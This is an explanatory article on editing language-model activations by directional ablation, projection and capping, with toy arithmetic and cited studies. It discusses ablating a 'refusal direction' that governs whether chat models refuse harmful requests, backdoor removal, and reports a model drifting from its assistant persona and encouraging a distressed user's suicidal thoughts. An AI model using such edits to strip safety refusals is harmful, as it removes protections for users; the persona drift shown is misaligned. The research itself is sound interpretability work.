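# Directional ablation, subspace projection and one-sided capping of residual activations in language models

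## The residual stream, directions and coordinates

Directional ablation, subspace projection and one-sided capping are three ways of editing a language model's internal state while it produces text. They change the intermediate results that the model computes, but not its weights, the numbers set during training. All three rely on the observation that many concepts, such as whether a statement is true or whether a chatbot is still in its usual assistant persona, correspond to directions in the space of these intermediate results. Someone who knows a concept's direction can try to weaken or limit the concept while leaving most of the computation unchanged.

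### One vector per token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one, called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer computes a function F of the incoming vector x and adds the result back, so the outgoing vector is x + F(x). After the last layer, a step called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token that could come next.

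Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. In a toy model with three numbers per token, the embedding might be (1, 1, 0), the first layer might add (3, −2, 1) and the second (1, 1, 1), making the stream (5, 0, 2). Real streams have hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

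Each token has its own stream. The attention part of a layer reads from one token's stream and writes to another's, so the state at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. Information stays in a stream until a later layer cancels it by writing its negative, so an edit at one layer reaches every layer above it.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. So there is no reason to expect any single number in the vector to mean anything by itself. Rotation preserves the angles between vectors, which is why work on the residual stream uses directions rather than single entries.

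The standard mathematics of directional edits assumes a single residual stream, but some recent models widen it into several parallel vectors per token, as the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of this type with four streams, and they note that most interpretability methods assume only one. When they blanked two streams, restoring one of them undid on average between 58 and 84 per cent of the change in the model's predictions, depending on the pair. Content that an edit removes from one stream may therefore survive in another.

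### Coordinates and remainders

A direction is a vector v of length one in the space of the residual stream. Take v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), whose length is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. To find how far a state h extends along v, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. This is the dot product v·h, and its value p is the coordinate of h along v. For the toy state h = (5, 0, 2),

p = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 3.

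The part of h that lies along v is 3v = (1.8, 2.4, 0). Subtracting it from h leaves (3.2, −2.4, 2), which is orthogonal (at right angles) to v because their dot product is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. Every state splits in exactly one way into a multiple of v and an orthogonal remainder, so we can change the coordinate without changing the remainder. A state that points away from v has a negative coordinate.

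Coordinates also add up across layers. The embedding (1, 1, 0) has coordinate 1.4, the first layer adds 0.2 and the second adds 1.4, for a total of 3.

### Why concepts might lie along directions

The idea that directions represent features predates the transformer. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that, in the word vectors of an earlier kind of network, the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states the general claim, now called the linear representation hypothesis, that a network's state is a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature of the input, where the weights are the strengths of the features. The paper argues for this partly on grounds of efficiency. Most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, so a layer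 can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step, by a dot product. Other formats are possible but would usually require extra layers.

Much of the evidence fits the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews this evidence, including a case from the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues took a model trained on Othello moves and read the board from its internal state with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a dot product with that state. Probes for black against white stones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent. The information lay along directions, but not the ones a human would have tried first. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites Marks and Tegmark's "truth direction", along which a linear probe separates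 true from false statements across topics and datasets.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false. Engels and colleagues found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the numbers in two-digit sums follow a spiral. An edit along one direction needs only the weak form, that some features are directions, but the concept being edited must be one of them in the model and layer at hand. Lee and colleagues argue that evidence for one combination of concept, model and layer does not carry over to another. The choice of layer matters a good deal. Agarwal and colleagues studied sycophancy, hallucination, truthfulness and several other behaviours in a 28-layer model, and found that probes and interventions worked best at the 15th layer. Directions can also change from one layer to the next, according to *Understanding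 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

A successful probe shows that the state contains some information, but not that the later layers use it. Testing whether they do requires changing the state and observing the effect on the output, which explains much of the interest in ablation.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, but a language model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* proposes that networks store features along almost orthogonal directions, which causes some interference between them.

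Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a small case of three directions in a plane at 120° to one another. The dot product of any two is −0.5. If a state holds only the second concept, at strength 4, a reading along the first direction gives −2, although the first concept is absent. No arrangement can make every dot product zero when there are more directions than dimensions, because for n directions in d dimensions the squared dot products over all ordered pairs add up to at least n(n − d)/d. For three directions in a plane the minimum is 1.5, which the 120° arrangement attains, and for five it is 7.5.

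In high dimensions, the overlap between any two feature directions can be small. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if each feature is read with a dot product and at most k features are active at once, a width proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features, up to a fixed error. Squaring the number of features only doubles this width, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples it. A model can therefore store a very large number of concepts, provided that any one passage of text involves few of them.

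*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that related concepts overlap in meaningful ways, so not all overlap is a side effect of packing. The evidence comes from a fairly small set of features with human ratings.

In the running example, suppose that the toy model represents a different concept along u = (1, 0, 0), so that v·u = 0.6. The state h = (5, 0, 2) could then consist of five units of u and two units of something along the third axis, with no contribution from the concept behind v, yet its coordinate along v is still 3. Garg and colleagues describe how a probe for "cat" can avoid such interference from "happy", even if the two concepts' directions overlap, as long as the probe itself is orthogonal to the "happy" direction. Basic directional edits, however, use the same v to read the state and to change it, so they are exposed to the interference.

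### Finding a direction by difference in means

The usual way to find a direction for a behaviour is to collect replies that show it and replies that do not, record the residual stream state at one layer for each reply, average the states in each group, and subtract one average from the other. The example below has two replies in each group.

| Reply | State | Coordinate along v |
|---|---|---|
| With the behaviour | (4, 5, 1) | 6.4 |
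| With the behaviour | (6, 3, 3) | 6.0 |
| Without it | (1, 1, 2) | 1.4 |
| Without it | (3, −1, 2) | 1.0 |

The averages are (5, 4, 2) for replies with the behaviour and (2, 0, 2) for replies without it. Their difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction used in the running example. Along v, replies with the behaviour average 6.2 and replies without it average 1.2, not zero. The state in the running example has a value of 3 along v, which is between the two averages.

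*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) measures how well a direction separates the groups by dividing the gap between the two average coordinates by the typical spread within a group. Here the score is 5/0.2 = 25, far higher than real replies would give. A high score doesn't guarantee that the direction represents the intended concept. If all the replies with the behaviour were also longer, the difference in means would partly reflect length. Researchers therefore try to match the two groups, often by pairing two replies to the same prompt.

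The earliest version of the method, Activation Addition, used one pair of contrasting prompts; *From Weights to Activations* (2026) gives "Love" and "Hate" as an example. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes how this developed into Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages over many pairs. Inference-Time Intervention, a related method for truthfulness, takes the mean difference between true and false examples in individual attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) instead of in the residual stream.

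Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give a larger example in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open-weight models answer the same questions both as themselves and in the role of 275 characters, such as a bard, a ghost or a consultant. They averaged the states over the tokens of each reply and subtracted the mean of the role-playing vectors from the mean of the default ones. This gives a direction pointing towards the models' normal assistant persona. The coordinate along this direction can be used to measure how close a model is to that persona. In a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress, the coordinate moved away from the assistant end over successive turns, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

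### From pushing to editing

The simplest way to use a direction v is to add it to the activation x. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) writes this additive steering as x ← x + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the push. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a typical set-up, which adds a mean difference scaled to unit length at layer 40 at every token. It reserves half of the 100 test items for finding the direction and uses a run at α = 0 as the control. Lu and colleagues steered along their axis in a similar way. A slight push away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities, and a harder push often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

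With α = −2, the running state moves from (5, 0, 2) to (3.8, −1.6, 2), and its coordinate falls from 3 to 1. Additive steering shifts every state by the same amount, regardless of where it started, so a reply already at the harmless average of 1.2 would move to −0.8, lower than any example in the table.

The three edits change the running state. Full ablation, another name for directional ablation, sets the coordinate along v to zero at every token, leaving only the remainder (3.2, −2.4, 2). Subspace projection removes every component of the state that lies in the span of several directions at once. A cap lowers the coordinate to a threshold τ if it is above τ and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. Researchers use such edits to test whether removing a direction changes a behaviour. They also use them to restrain behaviour, as Lu and colleagues did when they held their models within the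 normal range of the Assistant Axis.

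## Removing one coordinate

Full ablation subtracts from a state h the part that lies along the direction v, so the edited state is

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

In the running example, where v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), removing the coordinate along v turns h = (5, 0, 2) into h′ = (3.2, −2.4, 2). The new coordinate along v is v·h′ = v·h − (v·h)(v·v), which is zero because v has length one, so v·v = 1.

The term "directional ablation" goes back at least to October 2023, when *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues) used it for removing activations only along one direction, in this case the direction for positive or negative sentiment. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely governed whether 13 open-weight chat models refused harmful requests. Their study gave the method its standard formulation, and later work such as *Concept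 Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) credits them with it.

### Properties of the formula

If v is a column of numbers and vᵀ is the same numbers in a row, then (v·h)v equals (vvᵀ)h, and the edit becomes multiplication by a fixed matrix:

h′ = (I − vvᵀ)h.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and the entry of vvᵀ in row i and column j is the product of the ith and jth entries of v. In the example, the rows of I − vvᵀ are (0.64, −0.48, 0), (−0.48, 0.36, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying this matrix by (5, 0, 2) gives (3.2, −2.4, 2) again. Since the edit is a matrix multiplication, ablating a sum of vectors gives the same result as ablating each vector and adding the results.

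Applying the edit a second time changes nothing, because the first application has already removed the coordinate along v. Algebraically, (I − vvᵀ)(I − vvᵀ) = I − 2vvᵀ + v(vᵀv)vᵀ = I − vvᵀ, since vᵀv = 1.

Full ablation is also the smallest change that brings the coordinate to zero. Any change e can be split into a multiple av and a part w orthogonal to v. To bring a coordinate of p to zero, a must equal −p, whatever w is. The squared length of e is then p² + |w|², which is smallest when w is zero. In the example, the smallest change has length 3. Setting the first entry of h to zero would also work, since (0, 0, 2) is orthogonal to v, but that change has length 5 and alters the part of h orthogonal to v.

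Because v appears twice in the formula, replacing v with −v gives the same result. Subtracting the two group averages in the wrong order therefore doesn't change the ablation, but it reverses additive steering.

The length of v matters much more. Suppose someone forgets to divide the difference in means by its length and uses w = (3, 4, 0), which is 5v. Then w·h = 15, and the formula gives (5, 0, 2) − 15 × (3, 4, 0) = (−40, −60, 2), whose coordinate along v is −72. In general, using a vector of length c leaves a coordinate of (1 − c²)p. A slight error does little harm (a length of 1.01 leaves −0.06 in the example), but any length above √2 makes the coordinate larger in magnitude than it was. The formula h′ = h − (w·h / w·w)w works for any length.

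When v comes from a difference in means, ablation gives the two groups the same average, since their averages differed only along v. The four example replies in the previous section become (0.16, −0.12, 1) and (2.4, −1.8, 3) with the behaviour, and (0.16, −0.12, 2) and (2.4, −1.8, 2) without it. Both groups now average (1.28, −0.96, 2). They are still distinguishable because the third entry is 2 in every reply without the behaviour and 1 or 3 in the others. A later layer may therefore still be able to recover the concept from what remains after the coordinate along v is set to zero.

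### How normalization enlarges the remainder

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a state is p² plus the squared length of the remainder. Ablation therefore shortens every state whose coordinate is nonzero. In the example, the squared length falls from 29 to 20.

This has a side effect, because the parts of a transformer normalize a state before they read it. The usual method is RMSNorm, which *Centered Ablation* (2026) writes as

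N(h) = Gh / rms(h),

where rms(h) is the square root of the average squared entry and G multiplies each entry by a gain set in training. With all gains equal to 1, the divisor in the example falls from √(29/3) ≈ 3.11 to √(20/3) ≈ 2.58. The third entry of the state is 2 both before and after the edit, but the next component reads it as 0.64 before and 0.77 after. The whole remainder grows by a factor of √(29/20) ≈ 1.20.

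The factor is 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the coordinate divided by the length of the state. In the toy example c is 0.56, which is very high. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a single direction usually accounts for much less of the length. When c is 0.1, the factor enlarges the remainder by only half a per cent.

The evidence on how much this matters comes mostly from ablating whole components instead of directions. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied how the rest of a model partly makes up for a disabled component, which is called self-repair. They zeroed one attention head in a small model, Pythia-160M, and looked at the 2 per cent of tokens where the head contributed most to the prediction. The divisor fell on all of those tokens. They estimated that normalization accounts for possibly 30 per cent of self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu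 (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put its share at 4.5 per cent at most. The two figures describe different interventions. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu disturbed one or two neurons that carry a true-or-false verdict in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is probably closer to removing a single direction. Researchers can exclude the effect altogether by reusing the divisors from the unedited run, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does.

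### Strength

A strength s turns full ablation into a graded edit:

h′ = h − s(v·h)v.

The new coordinate is (1 − s)p, and the remainder stays the same. The table shows the effect on the running state.

| Strength s | Edited state | Coordinate | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (6.8, 2.4, 2) | 6 | 56 |
| 0 | (5, 0, 2) | 3 | 29 |
| 0.5 | (4.1, −1.2, 2) | 1.5 | 22.25 |
| 1 | (3.2, −2.4, 2) | 0 | 20 |
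| 2 | (1.4, −4.8, 2) | −3 | 29 |

A negative strength amplifies the coordinate. At s = 2, the coordinate keeps its size but changes sign, so the edit reflects the state across the hyperplane perpendicular to v. This reflection preserves the state's length, so the next normalization has no change in length to correct. Applying the edit again restores the original state.

A reflection replaces a concept with its opposite, if it has one, rather than just removing it. In an online discussion, Arditi gave a "rough mental model" in which some features, such as sentiment, vary continuously from very bad to extremely good, and steering works well in both directions. For a feature that is either present or absent, a strongly negative coordinate may not correspond to anything in ordinary text.

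Ahmad and colleagues measured the effects of intermediate strengths. On their scale, +1 is the unedited signal, 0 is its removal and −1 is its inversion. These correspond to strengths of 0, 1 and 2, except that their zero is the midpoint between two contrasting prompts. They tracked 81 directions that later components write, and the contributions of 68 of them to the verdict rose or fell reliably with the signal. At least in this task, the relation was nearly linear between +1 and −1, so half the strength had about half the effect on the components downstream. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the responses at settings in between fairly well. Beyond full inversion, the response levelled off.

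The total effect of an edit's strength depends on how many times the edit is applied. Each edit at strength s multiplies the coordinate by 1 − s. If nothing else changed the coordinate between edits, ten edits at half strength would reduce a coordinate of 3 to about 0.003, and an even number of reflections (s = 2) would leave it unchanged.

### Choosing layers, tokens and directions

In the running example, the embedding contributes 1.4 to the coordinate, the first layer 0.2 and the second layer 1.4. Suppose each layer writes the same vector whatever it reads. Zeroing the coordinate after the embedding then leaves a final value of 0.2 + 1.4 = 1.6, more than half of the original 3.0. Zeroing it after the second layer leaves a final value of zero, but by then both layers have read the coordinate and may have used it. Keeping the coordinate at zero throughout requires an edit after the embedding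 and after each layer.

In a real model, later layers respond to the edit and can write the component back. If the prompt contains the word "terrible", a later layer can recompute the sentiment from the rest of the activation. Attention can also copy the component from a token that the edit did not cover. Ahmad and colleagues found that many neurons constantly write in the direction opposite to the main signal. When an edit weakens the signal, these neurons' opposing output shrinks in proportion, so the model's output changes less than expected. They found this effect for most of the 68 directions they studied.

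For this reason *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed a direction at all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, although it had computed the direction only at layer 40. The target behaviour, answering a mildly awkward request with a clarifying question, fell from 21 of 50 test items to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves of the data swapped roles. Removing the direction at every layer therefore eliminated most of the behaviour, but not all of it.

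An edit after the last layer has a much narrower effect. To predict each new token, attention uses stored information about earlier tokens, which the last layer computes from the previous layer's output. *Centered Ablation* points out that an edit to the final state therefore never enters this store. The edit directly changes only the scores for the next token, and it affects later tokens only by changing which token the model picks.

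The choice of tokens can matter as much as the choice of layers. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) tested Pythia-2.8b on one-sentence film reviews that the model had already classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction at every layer by setting the coordinate to its average instead of zero. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent when the edit was applied at every token, where guessing would give 50, and to 82 per cent when it was applied only at commas. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model had evidently gathered the sentiment of the preceding phrase there, and an edit restricted to emotional words would have missed it. Replacing the entire state at each comma with an average state lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points, compared with 18 for editing the one direction, so almost all the useful information at the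 commas lay along v.

Ablation can use one direction for all layers or a separate direction for each. A shared direction is simpler, and it worked with the layer-40 direction in Llama. But directions may rotate from layer to layer, so *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) removes a separate set of directions from the stream at each layer. Neither choice helps if the concept takes different forms in different contexts. Abdullaev and colleagues found that the states for a single concept often form several clusters, which a single difference in means averages together. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a single sentiment direction may miss variation that depends on how a word is used. This could be one reason accuracy on the film reviews stayed above chance.

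### Building the edit into the weights

Editing every state while the model runs requires extra code at each layer. The alternative is to change the weights once so that no part of the model can write along v. Arditi calls this "just a nice trick" and mathematically equivalent to the run-time edit, and the proof of equivalence is short.

Let P = I − vvᵀ. Each layer adds to the residual stream twice, once from attention and once from its MLP, the part that processes each token separately. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits weights in this way to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. It writes each addition as Wz, where W is a matrix and z is the component's internal activations. Some models also add a bias b, which makes the general form Wz + b.

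We can compare two versions of a model. Version A keeps the original weights and multiplies the state by P at run time, after the embedding and after every addition. Version B has no run-time edit and instead uses modified weights, with PW in place of every output matrix W, Pb in place of every bias b, and Pe in place of every embedding vector e.

Both versions start from the same state, Pe, where e is the original embedding. Suppose that they still agree at every token just before some component, and call the state x. It has no component along v, so Px = x. The component reads the same states with the same reading weights in both versions, so it computes the same z. In version A the next state is

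P(x + Wz + b) = Px + PWz + Pb = x + PWz + Pb.

In version B the component adds PWz + Pb directly, which gives the same state. The two versions therefore have the same state after every component and produce the same next-token scores.

The toy model shows the same thing in numbers, again on the assumption that its layers write the same vectors whatever they read.

| Written by | Original vector | Vector with v removed |
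|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1, 0) | (0.16, −0.12, 0) |
| First layer | (3, −2, 1) | (2.88, −2.16, 1) |
| Second layer | (1, 1, 1) | (0.16, −0.12, 1) |
| Sum | (5, 0, 2) | (3.2, −2.4, 2) |

The sum on the right is the state that full ablation produced at the start.

Computing PW = W − v(vᵀW) subtracts from each column of W its component along v. P must multiply W on the left, the side that outputs to the residual stream. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) analyses a projection on the other side, which removes one pattern from the component's internal activations, along with any output that pattern would have produced. This is a different edit, because the vector it removes from the stream need not lie along v.

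The weight edit corresponds to removing one shared direction at every layer and every token. It cannot be limited to certain tokens, such as commas, and switching it off for a single conversation requires restoring the old weights.

### When the two edits differ

The proof requires editing everything that writes to the stream, including the embedding, which is easy to overlook. In the toy model, leaving the embedding unedited leaves a coordinate of 1.4 at every layer, because the edited layers cannot write along v and so cannot cancel it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) targets the embeddings themselves when erasing knowledge from a model. Models that learn a separate vector for each position in the text also add those vectors to the stream, so the edit must cover them too.

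Editing a single component leaves even more behind. Khemais shows that this deletes one term from the sum exactly, whereas projecting the whole stream also removes what other components have written along the same direction. The deletion can also change what the other components write, since they read a different state. Khemais found across 39 ablations in small transformers trained on a synthetic task that a simple subtraction predicted the edited model's behaviour less accurately when this knock-on effect was larger.

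The weight edit and the run-time edit also stop being equivalent at partial strength. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) uses a partial-strength weight edit, which multiplies each contribution's coordinate by 1 − s once. At half strength, the toy coordinate ends at 1.5. A run-time edit after every addition halves the older contributions again each time, so the coordinate goes from 1.4 to 0.7, then from 0.9 to 0.45, and finally from 1.85 to 0.925. To match the weight edit, the run-time edit would have to scale each new contribution before it is added to the stream.

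Using a separate direction for each layer causes a related problem. Projecting the second layer's direction out of that layer's weights leaves in place what the embedding and first layer have already written along it, which a run-time edit also removes.

Some models normalize a component's output before adding it to the stream, and in these models the weight edit can fail to remove the coordinate along v. For example, the first layer's edited vector is (2.88, −2.16, 1). If the gains are 1, 2 and 1, RMSNorm divides the vector by its RMS, 2.16, and doubles the second entry, which gives a coordinate of −0.80 along v. Without the weight edit the coordinate would have been −0.65, so the edit moved it further from zero. Removing Gv from W instead of v would bring the coordinate to zero, but the rest of the vector would still differ from what a run-time edit leaves. The simplest solution is to edit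 at run time, after the normalization.

Models with several parallel residual streams need an edit in every stream. Before each addition, a matrix mixes the streams, making each new stream a weighted average of the old ones (see the update rule in Peng and colleagues). If two streams each have a coordinate of 3 along v and an edit zeroes only one, equal mixing brings both to 1.5. If the edit covers every stream, the proof still holds, because an average of vectors with no component along v has none either. Removing a concept this way assumes that it lies along the same direction in every stream. If its direction differs between streams, mixing can carry the concept from a stream where an edit has removed one direction into a stream where the concept lies along another.

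## Choosing the value that replaces the coordinate

Full ablation sets the coordinate along v to zero, but the coordinate is not necessarily zero in ordinary text. In the running example, replies without the behaviour average 1.2 along v, so ablation changes these replies too and gives them a lower value than any reply in the sample. An edit meant to remove a behaviour should instead set the coordinate to the value it has when the behaviour is absent. This baseline value is not easy to find.

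### Why zero need not mean "absent"

Zero would be a natural baseline if states were scattered evenly around the origin, but they cluster far away from it. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each state as μ plus noise, where μ is a long vector that all states at a layer share. As a result, two random states from the same layer point in similar directions, and their cosine is often above 0.5. (The cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

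Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured the distance from the origin to the mean of the states. It grows from 35 to 379 through the layers of GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 in Gemma-2, while the spread around the mean is only a fraction of that. Even a direction nearly orthogonal to such a long mean can therefore have a large average coordinate. If v has a cosine of 0.1 with a mean of length 379, ordinary text has an average coordinate of about 38 along v, and full ablation moves every state by roughly that much, whatever the text is about.

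The difference in means doesn't prevent this. Subtracting one average from the other cancels what they share but doesn't make the result orthogonal to it. In the example, the difference (3, 4, 0) and the average benign state (2, 0, 2) have a dot product of 6.

Setting the coordinate to zero can also do harm. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that zero is sometimes a highly unusual value for a component's output, so it can act as a strong signal to the components that take it as input.

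### Zero, a mean or a value from another prompt

Replacing the coordinate p with any chosen value c takes a small change to the ablation formula:

h′ = h − (p − c)v.

The remainder stays the same, and the new coordinate is c. Setting c to zero gives full ablation again. The table shows the result of several choices of c for the running state (5, 0, 2), whose coordinate is 3.

| Replacement value | c | Edited state |
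|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | (3.2, −2.4, 2) |
| Mean of replies without the behaviour | 1.2 | (3.92, −1.44, 2) |
| Mean of all four replies | 3.7 | (5.42, 0.56, 2) |
| Value from one reply without the behaviour | 1.4 | (4.04, −1.28, 2) |
| Value from one reply with it | 6.4 | (7.04, 2.72, 2) |

Most of these options come from research that ablates whole components, such as attention heads, to find out what they do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component, and lists the alternatives in use. Mean ablation inserts the component's average value over a set of prompts, and resample ablation inserts its value from a different prompt.

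*Circuit Breaking* argues for the mean because it is the best general guess at an unknown value. The mean would be a natural default for a later component that had no access to the coordinate. But the mean depends on the mix of prompts. It is 3.7 with two replies of each kind, and would be 1.7 if nine replies in ten lacked the behaviour. With a mean of 3.7, mean ablation would raise the running state's coordinate instead of lowering it. That value is also far from all four replies' coordinates, which are 1.0, 1.4, 6.0 and 6.4. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the most common value instead, which avoids choosing a value in the gap between two groups.

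Resampling always gives a coordinate that the model has produced, though it may not fit the rest of the state. The result depends on which prompt supplies the coordinate, so researchers have to average over many draws.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that means and resampled values also leave some information in place, because they delete only what varies across the set of prompts. This is useful for isolating one task. If every prompt is in English, for example, the edit keeps the information that the text is English. It is a drawback if one wants to remove the constant information.

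Replacing a coordinate with its mean can preserve information about the prompt that the replacement is meant to remove. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that when the mean is taken separately at each position in the text, the last position of the longest prompt has only one value to average, so the mean is that prompt's own value. They instead search for the constant that damages the model's predictions least.

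The replacement value can greatly change a result. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, kept a small set of components that seemed to produce a prediction and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases when the others were set to zero, and in 3 per cent when they were given values from other text. Using zero makes this kind of test easier to pass, probably because values from other text push the output towards other words and zeros don't.

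### Affine concept editing

The mean of the examples without a behaviour is usually the best baseline for restraining it. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue for this baseline in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*. They argue that earlier work assumed, without giving a reason, that a concept is absent at the zero vector. A behaviour is usually present to some degree in a network's typical states, which are far from the origin. The strength of a concept is then an affine function of the state, a dot product plus a constant.

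Their method, affine concept editing, uses the formula above with c set to the benign mean, and then optionally adds a multiple of the difference in means:

h′ = h − (p − c)v + αr.

Here r is the difference in means before it is scaled to length one, so r = (3, 4, 0) in the example. Setting α = 0 gives every state a coordinate of 1.2, the average for replies without the behaviour, and setting α = 1 gives every state 6.2, the average for replies with it.

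Additive steering shifts every state by the same amount, so the same α can produce the behaviour on one prompt and not on another. Marshall and colleagues wanted each value of α to produce the same degree of the behaviour on every prompt. In tests on ten models, their edit came closer to this than additive steering did, but control was still imperfect. They suggest that the direction may be flawed or that the edit may not erase all the information.

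Their most striking result comes from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network. Full ablation at a middle layer made it output strings of digits and word fragments, while the version with the offset produced coherent text. Full ablation also changed the states much more in this model than in Llama 2. We would expect this if the benign mean lay far from zero along v, but the evidence comes from a single model.

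The same objection to zero applies to concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes directions while a model is being trained.

A baseline also has to be fitted at the layer and token positions where it will be used. The mean grows roughly tenfold between the early and late layers of GPT-2, so one value of c can't serve every layer. *Centered Ablation*, by Quy-Anh Dang and Chris Ngo, reports that a baseline fitted at the last token of the prompt was wrong for the tokens that the model then generated, and that the errors had opposite signs in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

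### What ablation does at the last layer

Dang and Ngo also explain why plain ablation disturbs some models much more than others. They study an edit after the last layer, where only the final normalization and the unembedding follow, so they can calculate its effect on the output exactly.

Write the scores for all possible next tokens as ℓ(h) = W·N(h), where W is the unembedding matrix and N(h) = Gh/rms(h) is the normalization from the previous section. For a state with d entries, rms(h) is the length |h| divided by √d. Replacing h with h − pv gives

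ℓ(h′) = t[ℓ(h) − √d κ f],

where κ = p/|h| is the cosine between the state and v, and f = WGv lists how much the direction v contributes to each token's score. The factor t = 1/√(1 − κ²) is the enlargement that normalization causes. It is the same positive number for every token, so it doesn't affect which token comes first.

Ablation at the last layer therefore subtracts a multiple of a fixed list of numbers, f, from the scores. The state determines only the multiple, through the cosine κ.

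We can check this in the toy model with all gains equal to 1. Suppose a token's row in W is (1, 1, 0). Its score before the edit is 5/3.11 = 1.61, and its entry in f is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. With κ = 0.557 and √3 ≈ 1.73, the formula gives 1.20 × (1.61 − 1.73 × 0.557 × 1.4) = 0.31. Computing the score directly from the edited state (3.2, −2.4, 2) gives 0.8/2.58, which is also 0.31.

Dang and Ngo used the formula to predict the first token that eight edited models would produce, always choosing the token with the highest score. The prediction was right for 96.1 per cent of prompts overall and for 82.1 per cent with Gemma-2-9B, the lowest result.

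### Overlap with the common mean

The formula shows what goes wrong when states share a long common mean. Let m̂ be the unit vector in the direction of the average benign state. (Dang and Ngo average the states after normalizing them, but this makes almost no difference in the models where they compared the two.) The overlap of v with the common mean is

ω = |v·m̂|.

Because benign states all point roughly along m̂, their average cosine with v is close to ω in size, not zero. So the edit changes the scores on ordinary text unrelated to the behaviour. Reducing the edit's strength doesn't solve this, because it shrinks the intended effect in the same proportion.

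Centered Ablation removes the common mean from the direction and then ablates along the new direction u:

u = (v − (v·m̂)m̂) / √(1 − ω²).

Since u is orthogonal to m̂, the average benign coordinate along u is zero, so zero is the correct baseline and no offset is needed.

In the example, m̂ = (0.71, 0, 0.71) and ω = 0.42. Subtracting the overlap from v leaves (0.3, 0.8, −0.3), which has length 0.91, so u = (0.33, 0.88, −0.33). The average reply without the behaviour, (2, 0, 2), has a coordinate of zero along u, so it stays unchanged. The average reply with the behaviour, (5, 4, 2), has a coordinate of 4.53. The two averages were 5 apart along v, so the new direction keeps 91 per cent of the separation. In general, it keeps a share of √(1 − ω²). The largest overlap among the eight models was 0.471, in Gemma-2-9B, which gives a share of 88 per cent.

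The result depends on which mean one projects out. Using the average of all four replies, (3.5, 2, 2), would give an overlap of 0.82 and keep only 57 per cent of the separation, because this average contains part of the behaviour. Dang and Ngo found that centring on the pooled mean removed the signal in their experiments. The common mean also differs from the axis along which states vary most. In the three models they checked, that axis was almost parallel to v, so removing it would have destroyed the direction.

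### Effects on ordinary text

Dang and Ngo's main experiments used a refusal direction. Gemma-2-9B, which had the greatest overlap, repeated a few words endlessly on 50 per cent of test prompts under plain ablation and on 1 per cent under Centered Ablation.

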